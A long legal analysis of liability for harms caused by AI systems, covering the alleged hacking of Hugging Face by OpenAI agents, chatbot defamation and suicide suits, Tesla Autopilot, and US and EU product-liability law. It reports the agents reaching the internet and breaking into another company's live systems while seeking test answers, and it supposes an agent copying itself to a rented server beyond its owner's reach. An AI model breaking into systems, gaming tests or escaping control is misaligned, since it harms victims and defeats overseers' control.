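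The nuisance claim may require some proof of knowledge. When a California appeals court held paint companies liable for lead paint in 2017, it relied on evidence that they had promoted the paint while knowing it was dangerous. But knowledge of a general hazard like that is much easier to prove than knowledge of a particular break-in. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

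Bonta is asking for court orders, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. Counting each of the 700 agents as one violation would give $3.5 million (700 × $2,500 × 2), while counting each of a million misled users would give $5 billion.

The European Commission is looking into incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic agents under the AI Act. It gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and about three weeks later it sent companies requests for information, Risto Uuk of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute told Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). The Commission can fine developers for negligent as well as intentional breaches, so it would not have to prove that anyone meant to hack Hugging Face.

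It is less clear whether the Act covers the incident. The Act exempts research and testing before a model's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that the agents were part of an internal experiment, and the Commission could answer that the experiment stopped being internal when it reached another company's live systems. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, says the Act is sufficient for autonomous agents. Stanciuc reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, wants a liability law that covers testing and development. Even if the Commission fined OpenAI, the money would not go to Hugging Face.

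### Attributing an agent's act to a person

An employer is normally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Agency law, which governs when one person's acts count as another's, could in principle treat an AI agent's acts the same way. But the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which US courts often follow, describes a computer program as an instrument of its user that cannot itself be a legal agent. Even if a court departed from that view, the company using the software would be liable under this rule only for wrongs the software itself committed. If software cannot know that a statement is false, it has not committed fraud, so the company would not be liable for fraud under this rule.

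This difficulty does not arise for most contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, provides that "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. A florist whose agent orders 500 roses instead of 50 therefore probably has to pay for all 500.

When knowledge matters, a court can consider what the people who wrote the program knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange sold ether at about 250 times the market price after a fault on the exchange. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that the buyers had made a mistake that the seller knew about. Singapore's highest court asked what the seller's programmer had known or believed when writing the program and up to the time of the trades. It found no knowledge of a mistake, so the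 seller won. This approach made sense because the program could only follow rules that its programmer had chosen, whereas nobody at OpenAI wrote a rule that led the agents to Hugging Face.

Courts have sometimes combined what different employees know and attributed it to the company. In 1987 a federal appeals court approved this in a case against the Bank of New England over unreported cash withdrawals. One OpenAI employee might have known that agents had reached the internet, and another that they were looking for test answers. Together, those facts might show that the company knew of a serious risk. Other courts have refused to infer a guilty intention from pieces of knowledge held by different employees, with good reason, since a large company's employees will collectively know almost everything.

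### Replacing intent with an objective standard

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs act on behalf of people but lack intentions of the kind the law recognises. If liability depends on intention, companies could escape it by using AI programs in place of employees. Ayres and Balkin would instead hold the people who design, deploy and use AI to objective standards. A court could presume that these people intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their actions, require them to take reasonable care, or impose strict liability.

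Ayres and Balkin apply this to defamation. American courts require proof that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth, because reporters who feared a lawsuit over every honest mistake would avoid public controversies. A program doesn't fear lawsuits, so Ayres and Balkin compare a model that produces false accusations to a badly designed product, and would ask what its makers did to reduce the risk.

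The presumption that people intend whatever their AI agents might foreseeably do is persuasive for civil claims, where the result is an award of money. It is much less persuasive for serious crimes, because it could send the florist to prison for choosing the wrong software. The speech argument is also less simple than it looks, because a company that fears lawsuits can make its model refuse to discuss public figures, which would deprive users of accurate information too.

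California's AB 316 is a smaller change. It bars the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but it leaves every other defence in place and creates no new right to sue.

AB 316 therefore helps most when someone already has a claim that doesn't depend on intent. In the LASST case, it should prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents. But OpenAI could still say that no employee knew about the access, and AB 316 doesn't relieve LASST of having to prove that knowledge. A court might have to decide when saying that nobody knew amounts to saying that the AI acted alone.

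On October 1, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would deal with hacking more directly. The AI Agent Accountability Act would make the companies behind AI agents liable when those agents hack into other people's systems (Lopez, 2026, *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*).

After the intrusion, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc writes, citing Politico. Coverage would depend on what a company's models can do, which tests can measure, and most users would not be covered. The framework would help victims more if they did not have to prove carelessness and could recover pure economic loss, such as a hacked company's spending on investigation and repairs.

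Porcaro thinks American tort law already has a suitable rule in strict liability for ultrahazardous activities. A company that blasts rock pays for the damage it causes, however careful it was, and Kahn gives the similar example of a tiger's owner. But American courts generally apply the rule to physical harm, so it fits an agent that damages a power station better than one that copies datasets.

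### Claims that don't depend on intent

Jake Moffatt won a claim against Air Canada over its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares, and the case involved no inquiry into intent. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Moffatt asked the chatbot about discounts. It answered that passengers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the airline did not give refunds after travel.

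Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. He saw no reason for a customer to have to check one part of the site against another. Because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, the customer, Moffatt, didn't have to show that anyone had lied. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and doesn't bind other courts.

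Under discrimination law, an employer can be liable for the effects of a hiring method it adopted in good faith. Under US guidelines from 1978, federal agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if one racial group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If software passes 30% of white applicants and 18% of Black applicants, the rate for Black applicants is only 60% of the rate for white applicants. The employer then has to show that the screening is related to the job and necessary for the business.

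Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. Every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination, and Workday argued that it was not his employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to it. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those based on the software's effects.

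Agency law applied more easily in *Mobley v. Workday* than it does to hacking, because the agent was a company rather than a program and the claim required no intent. In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action open to applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that job applicants can't bring effects-based claims under the age discrimination statute. Those decisions don't bind Lin, but they show that the claim could fail on appeal.

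Consumer protection law also looks mainly at conduct and its effects. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent in either case. If a company says it keeps its experimental agents contained but doesn't, the claim may be deceptive even if everyone at the company believed it.

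In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

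The FTC's remedies are weaker than its prohibitions. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, and since a 2021 Supreme Court decision it can't recover consumers' money through its main power to seek injunctions. To get penalties for a violation of one of its specific rules, it has to prove that the company knew or should have known it was breaking the rule.

Effects-based laws also depend on officials willing to enforce them. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination claims based on effects, which left more of the enforcement to private claimants like Mobley.

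### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covers guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The chatbot first replied that it couldn't open the link he had given it, then produced a summary in which someone accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The real lawsuit didn't mention Walters. Riehl soon found that the accusation was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

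Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on several independent grounds. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors and its earlier statement about the link. Walters was a public figure, so he had to prove knowledge or recklessness. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the output, and general awareness that ChatGPT makes mistakes was not enough. Walters had not shown negligence either, since OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and warned users about them. He also admitted that he suffered no actual harm.

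Ayres and Balkin's approach would have removed only one of these obstacles. Walters would still have lost because he showed neither negligence nor damage, so the case is weak evidence that the intent requirement leaves real victims without a remedy. A trial court's ruling also doesn't bind other courts. A better test would be a case in which an employer believed an AI's false accusation and withdrew a job offer.

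A specific complaint to the developer can also supply the missing knowledge, because the company can then no longer say that nobody there knew about the problem. The activist Robby Starbuck told Meta in August 2024 that its chatbot was falsely linking him to the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. He sued in April 2025, alleging that the false statements had continued, and Meta settled that August.

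### Users who could not have controlled the agent

The cases suggest that it doesn't matter whether an AI system produced the result when liability depends on what a company did, what it told people or what effects its methods had. But where the law requires knowledge or intent, the claimant has to find a person who had it. This is hardest when an agent causes a foreseeable kind of harm but nobody foresaw the specific instance. Legislators can cover these harms by adding a civil claim based on foreseeable risk, while keeping the intent requirement for serious crimes.

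But laws that ignore intent can hold the wrong person liable. Air Canada chose its chatbot, could test it and profited from it, but the florist can't inspect the agent's training or watch every step it takes. If the florist had to pay for any break-in, a small business would in effect be insuring the developer's product. It would be fairer to hold users responsible for their instructions and for ignoring obvious warnings, and developers for how the agent behaves in normal use.

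That division works less well when the developer has published the model's weights, since anyone can change the model and run it on their own machines. Kahn lists damage to open-source development among the drawbacks of strict liability. He also warns that strict liability could push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. A company that must pay for harm its agents cause at a law firm may prefer to run the legal service itself.

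California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. But Lopez, who founded an organisation called the AI Rights Institute, warns that an agent might have no identifiable owner if it copied itself to a rented server and paid the bills from its own cryptocurrency wallet. Lopez says nobody has documented such a system yet, but no technical barrier prevents one. The Linux Foundation has begun a project to register agents so that victims can trace them to whoever launched them. Registration would help with agents whose owners cooperate, but those are also the easiest agents to deal with under existing law.

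## Product liability for AI in United States courts

The florist who can't inspect an AI agent's training is in much the same position as Donald MacPherson, who could not tell that one wheel of his Buick was made of defective wood. The spokes crumbled while he was driving, and the crash injured him. Buick had bought the wheel from another company. Manufacturers then generally owed a duty of care only to their own customers, and Buick had no contract with MacPherson because it had sold the car to a dealer. New York courts made an exception for inherently dangerous goods such as poisons. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo extended the exception to anything that would foreseeably endanger life if made carelessly. He wrote that precedents from "the days of travel by stage coach" did not fit modern travel.

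In MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co. (1916), Cardozo brought cars under an old rule without help from a legislature, and people who trust courts to adapt to AI take the case as their model. But courts in other states didn't have to follow it, and Massachusetts did so only in 1946. Injured buyers also had to prove negligence or rely on a warranty. In 1963 the California Supreme Court held a manufacturer strictly liable for a defective home power tool, and most states adopted similar rules over the following years.

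A claimant now has to show that the thing was a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the harm. Adam Raine's parents brought such a case against OpenAI in August 2025 over its chatbot, ChatGPT. Their suit includes strict liability and negligence claims over both ChatGPT's design and its lack of warnings, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. The complaint alleges that Adam, 16, first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, and that ChatGPT kept the conversations going.

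### Products, services and ideas

Strict liability covers products but not services. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially. The definition also covers things such as electricity when people buy and use them much as they do tangible property. ChatGPT is intangible, and people use it on OpenAI's servers. In the California litigation, OpenAI has called it a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). But OpenAI also supplies the same model to a mass market and controls its design, two of the usual reasons for holding manufacturers strictly liable.

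In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. It held that product liability did not cover the ideas and information in the book. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, which the judges explained by comparing a chart to a compass. They suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product.

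The leading ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character and killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product for claims arising from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). The alleged defects included the lack of age checks.

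The Raines could use Conway's approach to challenge the lack of parental controls or ChatGPT's failure to end dangerous conversations. The approach is harder to apply to the claim that OpenAI made ChatGPT too agreeable, because that tendency appears only in what ChatGPT writes. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman calls Conway's distinction illusory because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does. That goes too far for age checks, which work the same way whatever the chatbot says, but he has a point about agreeableness. A court could instead ask whether a claimant objects to a particular idea or to a measurable tendency that engineers could reduce across all conversations.

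Judges have disagreed on the same question in suits accusing social media companies of addicting children. In autumn 2023, a state judge in Los Angeles held that the platforms were not products, while a federal judge in Oakland considered their features one by one and let some product claims proceed. *Garcia* extends the federal court's reasoning to chatbots, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026).

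But the Los Angeles judge let the negligence claims continue, and in March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. So a ruling that ChatGPT is a service would not end the Raines' case, but they would lose the considerable advantages of strict liability under California's rules on design defects.

### Defects in a trained model

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's intended design, like a cracked bottle from a sound production line. This category rarely fits AI, because every copy of a model has the same weights. A lawyer might argue that ChatGPT has a manufacturing defect if it departs from OpenAI's published rules for its behaviour. OpenAI could answer that its design is the model it trained. Treating every breach of the rules as a manufacturing defect would also give developers a reason to publish weaker rules.

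The Raines' main claim is that the design was defective, and courts have two tests for that. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. The Raines can argue that no parent expects a homework tool to discuss suicide with a child for months, and jurors could decide that without an expert. But California's courts reserve this test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, and OpenAI can argue that most people have no settled expectations about how a chatbot should handle a crisis.

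Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, taking into account the cost and drawbacks of a safer design. In many states, the claimant must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. In California, however, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, a rule that dates from 1978. Who bears the burden of proof matters a great deal for AI because the developer holds most of the test results and usage data.

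In a design-defect case, the claimant has to show that a different version of the product would have been safer, but doesn't have to explain the model's output. The opacity of language models therefore need not prevent a claim, although National Law Review reports doubt about whether design-defect law suits them for that reason. The safer version could keep the same model and change the app around it, for example by adding age checks or a program that ends a conversation after repeated warnings, or it could change the model's training.

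An earlier or later version of the model can also serve as the alternative design, and experts can test it by running the same conversation many times on each version, up to the user's last message, which is impossible with most products. If, in 1,000 runs each, the original gives a dangerous reply 120 times and the alternative six times, the alternative cuts the rate by 95%. That would be strong evidence of a safer design, but it would not prove that the user would have lived, because a different reply would have changed everything the user wrote afterwards.

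The alternative design must also be better overall. Suppose that ending conversations after repeated warnings would prevent ten suicides a year but interrupt 500,000 people who were in no danger, such as novelists. If a jury valued each life at $10 million and each interruption at $20, the benefit would be $100 million and the cost $10 million, so the original design would be defective. But if some of those 500,000 people had in fact been relying on the conversation for support, and there was one death for every 50,000 interruptions as a result, the change would cause as many deaths as it prevented. The dispute would depend on that death rate, which nobody knows.

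The choice of court affects what evidence the jury sees. Federal rules bar claimants from using later improvements to prove that a design was defective, but allow them as evidence that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes it. California's ban on such evidence doesn't apply to strict liability claims, so in state court the Raines could show a jury the parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025, after Adam's death.

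The last kind of defect is a failure to warn about a foreseeable risk. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off Character.AI if she had known the danger, and Conway thought that was enough for the claim to continue. Goldman asks whether a parent who didn't use the app would have seen a warning on it. For the Raines, a notice that only Adam saw might not have helped, but an alert sent to his parents could have. Some courts might treat an alert as part of the design because the company would have to build a way to send it.

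### The suits against Character Technologies and OpenAI

Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early, and *Garcia* ended in the January 2026 settlement. Character Technologies announced its bankruptcy that October. Other judges can still cite Conway's ruling, but it doesn't bind them.

At the start of 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy ordered that the Raines' case be coordinated with other suits against OpenAI, for a total of 12, or 13 according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle shared evidence and legal questions, including whether ChatGPT is a product. Murphy paused the cases until the court system assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). No judge in the proceeding appears to have decided the product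 question yet.

In three suits about the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can't be a product, much less a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

States have also begun to sue OpenAI, largely over its public statements. Bernard and Hendrix report that on October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits accusing the company of making unfounded safety claims and misusing children's data. Florida had sued in June, so courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims in parallel. These suits resemble the states' earlier claims against Meta, which settled in August.

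### Benavides v. Tesla

A car is plainly a product, so plaintiffs suing over driving software do not first have to show that a product is involved. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

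In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault for a fatal crash involving Autopilot and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The claimants had argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and should have warned them better about its limits.

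The verdict matters for chatbots because McGee's carelessness did not excuse Tesla. OpenAI says that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT by getting around its safeguards. Under product liability law, misuse usually defeats a claim only if the maker could not have foreseen it. Makers can foresee that drivers who trust a car to steer itself will look away, and that teenagers will test a chatbot's limits. A jury can still reduce the award to reflect the user's share of the fault.

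The trial judge refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. With Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation, that limit would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $172 million. The attorneys general argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. Accepting that argument would affect the size of the award but leave the finding of a defect in place.

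Tesla has settled most similar cases shortly before trial. In September 2026 it reached a confidential settlement over a 2023 crash in California in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine, killing the driver, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The judge had already found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed the fraudulent misrepresentation claim to proceed.

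### Section 230 and the First Amendment

An AI company could escape liability for a chatbot's words if courts treat them as someone else's content or as protected speech. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A person defamed in a Facebook post can therefore sue its author but generally not Facebook.

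Section 230 does not protect a service from claims over content it helped to create. ChatGPT's replies to Adam Raine were new text, so OpenAI would struggle to attribute them to another author, and according to National Law Review the defence is highly unlikely to succeed. It would be stronger if a chatbot only quoted a web page. Claims about design may avoid Section 230 in any case. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, because their claim concerned Snap's own product rather than a message someone had posted.

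The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct When Role Playing Chatbots Allegedly Harm Minors* recounts Character Technologies' argument that courts have consistently dismissed claims blaming media companies for speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also argued that its users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes, which let it claim protection without saying that it was the speaker. Goldman observes that the company could therefore still deny being the publisher in a defamation case.

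Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Goldman replies that words strung together are speech by definition, and AEI warns that a final ruling that the output is not speech would deter companies from developing generative AI. They are probably right that the output is speech. People read and understand it like any other text, and denying it protection could let governments censor what chatbots say about politics.

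Speech can still lead to liability. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected Michelle Carter's free-speech defence and upheld her manslaughter conviction. As a teenager, she had pressed her boyfriend by phone and text message to kill himself. The allegations against the chatbot companies are closer to her reckless pressure on one vulnerable person than to the release of a song or film to the public.

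Goldman argued in his comment on *Garcia* that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, because the government can't require websites to verify ages. A month after Conway's ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check ages. That decision weakens his argument, although the Court did not consider chatbots or general-purpose websites.

### The AI LEAD Act

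Supporters of legislation say case-by-case rulings take too long and leave too much unsettled. A family's rights may depend on the state it lives in. Legislators in all 50 states introduced AI bills in 2025, and 38 states enacted about 100 measures, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Appeals are slow because a defendant that loses a motion to dismiss in federal court can't automatically appeal right away, as the free-speech group FIRE explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. In *Benavides*, lawyers were still filing appeal briefs seven years after the crash. The appeals court never rules if the parties settle first, as they did in *Garcia*.

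Courts act faster when someone needs immediate protection. In the stalking case against OpenAI, the woman's lawyer said the judge took less than one business day to keep the man off ChatGPT, Bloomberg Law reported. OpenAI had already suspended his account. But a judge can issue an order about one user quickly because it doesn't require deciding whether ChatGPT is a product.

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in September. It would declare AI systems to be products, as the European Union has done for software, and let injured people sue in federal court. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express promises. They would also be liable for unreasonably dangerous defects, even if they had taken all possible care. The bill's definition of "design" includes a model's unexpected behaviour,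 which would defeat the argument that developers design only what they intend.

Some provisions go beyond what most courts now allow. Claimants could recover for financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress, which would fill much of the gap that Ramakrishnan identified in negligence law. Developers could not use their terms of service to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability. If a developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach, the company that deployed its system might have to pay instead.

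But the bill could make design claims harder to prove than they are under California law. Claimants would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable", while in California the manufacturer has to justify its design. This requirement applies to claims of careless design, but the bill doesn't make clear whether it also applies to strict liability claims. States could keep stronger protections, so the Raines would still have their state claims. The bill would help them most by establishing that ChatGPT is a product. It would not settle the speech question, because Congress can't remove a constitutional defence by statute.

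The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before its enactment. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says this raises concerns about due process and fairness. Applying the warranty and negligence provisions to past conduct seems easier to defend than imposing strict liability on a company that had reason to think it was selling a service.

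The AI LEAD Act has made little progress. Two more senators, Peter Welch and Angus King, signed on in March 2026, but PRIA's *AI LEAD Act*, a page that tracks the bill, lists no votes. Whitford (2026), *US Senate AI bill would bar kids, teens from companion chatbot use*, reports that in April a committee unanimously approved a narrower bill by Hawley, which would bar minors from using companion chatbots.

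In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue the developers of AI agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A separate Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### Objections to a federal product rule

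One objection to the AI LEAD Act is that it duplicates what courts already do. Conway treated a chatbot app as a product without a statute, and much of the bill's language on defects comes from existing product liability law. Even one of the bill's supporters, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, said that "of course" product liability should apply to AI, as quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. The objection is fairly strong for physical injury, since claimants can still sue for negligence if a judge decides that a chatbot is a service. It is weak for financial loss and emotional distress, where negligence claims seldom succeed.

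A more serious worry is that companies would withdraw useful systems. Conway let Garcia proceed against Google on the theory that Google had supplied a component of Character.AI, partly because the underlying model began at Google. Goldman fears that such rulings could make every company that licenses a model liable for what its customers build. Developers would then keep their models to themselves, and only a few large companies would be able to offer chatbots. Courts could reduce this risk by following the usual rule for components, under which a supplier is liable if the component is defective or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the final product. Garcia alleged that Google took a substantial part in the integration.

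Critics of product liability often cite small aircraft. American manufacturers shipped about 17,800 small planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and they blamed lawsuits. Rising fuel prices and the continued use of old planes also contributed to the decline. Congress then barred most suits over planes more than 18 years old, the claims that manufacturers found hardest to insure against, but left liability for newer planes in place. Production partly recovered. Congress could similarly limit how long an AI developer is liable for an old model that other people still run.

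## The European Union's revised product liability and its abandoned AI liability law

Since 1985, European Union law has limited how long manufacturers are liable for their products, generally to ten years from the date the company put the product on the market. A directive that member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026 keeps that limit and extends product liability to software, including AI. The European Commission also proposed a separate law on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

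The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, imposes strict liability for defects, as did the 1985 directive it replaces. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve, so injured people will sue under national statutes.

### Software as a product

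Article 4 defines "product" to include software. According to the recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret a directive, this applies whether the software runs on the customer's device or on the company's servers. OpenAI's argument in California that ChatGPT is a service would therefore fail in Europe. A digital service also counts as a component of a product if the product can't perform one of its functions without it, as with live traffic data in a navigation system.

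The revised directive still does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a reader who had followed an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when the columnist should have written minutes. The court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer could cite that ruling, and the user could reply that software built to answer questions had malfunctioned. The directive does not settle the point, but the user probably has the better argument, because the recitals exclude the content of files such as e-books, whereas a chatbot composes its answer on request.

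Article 2 of the directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a volunteer's code library into its own product and the library fails, the company is liable and the volunteer is not. A free product can still be part of a business, so the exemption seems unlikely to cover a company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers for its paid services, though the directive doesn't mention that case.

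### Defects that appear after sale

Under article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Unlike in many American states, claimants don't have to prove that a safer alternative design existed. Courts consider the foreseeable uses of the product, including misuse by children and distracted adults. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

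Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

Manufacturers of ordinary goods can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they sold the product. Article 11 largely removes this defence for software, because a manufacturer controls a product for as long as it can send updates. Suppose a company sells a robot lawnmower in 2027, and in 2029 researchers find that hackers can take control of it. If the company could send a security update but doesn't, and a hacker then drives the mower into a child, the company is liable. Under article 13, the hacker's part does not reduce what the company owes. If an update was available and a parent carelessly failed to install it, the parent might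 receive less compensation, or none.

### Who has to pay

Article 8 makes the manufacturer and the maker of any defective component liable. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer even if another company built it, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it to others also counts as the manufacturer. This could include a firm that retrains a model for a new purpose.

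If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the company that stores and ships the goods is liable. A shop becomes liable if someone asks it who supplied the product and it can't answer within a month. These rules work better for physical goods than for software that a customer downloads from an American server, since nobody imports the software or keeps it in a warehouse. But the AI Act requires many foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU, and injured people could probably sue that representative.

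Liability for the same damage is joint and several, as in many American states. Article 15 bars companies from limiting this liability in their terms of service and governments from capping it, as Germany did at €85 million under the old directive.

### Disclosure and presumptions

Under article 9, a claimant who has shown that their claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present technical material in an understandable form, which may mean preparing new documents. Such disclosure is familiar in American litigation, but it is a large change for some European countries. The law firm Reed Smith notes in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond what Belgian courts can now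 order.

Article 10 requires courts to presume some facts that the claimant would otherwise have to prove. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. A product that lacks legally required logs breaks such a rule, so a company can't benefit from failing to keep them. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if defects of that kind typically do.

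Under Article 10(4), if proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. This could apply, for example, when the claimant would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that an AI system was defective and, if it was, a 60% chance that the defect caused the injury. A German court normally has to be fully convinced of a fact, so the claim would fail. Under article 10(4), the court could presume both facts, although the chance that both are true is only 36% (0.6 × 0.6). The company may rebut either presumption. According to the recitals, this avoids reversing the burden of proof, but if the company's own engineers can't explain what the system did, the effect is much the same as reversing it.

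### The defence for undiscoverable defects

Under article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. What the manufacturer itself knew is irrelevant. For software, this test applies for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so the defence fails if the defect becomes discoverable while the manufacturer can still send an update.

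How much protection this gives AI developers depends on what courts treat as the defect. A developer could argue that no test would have revealed the particular failure that caused the injury. The claimant could answer that the defect was a general tendency to produce dangerous output, which everyone in the industry knew about. The recital on unexpected behaviour supports the claimant. If courts accepted the developer's view, liability for new AI systems would move a long way back towards negligence, though with the burden of proof on the developer.

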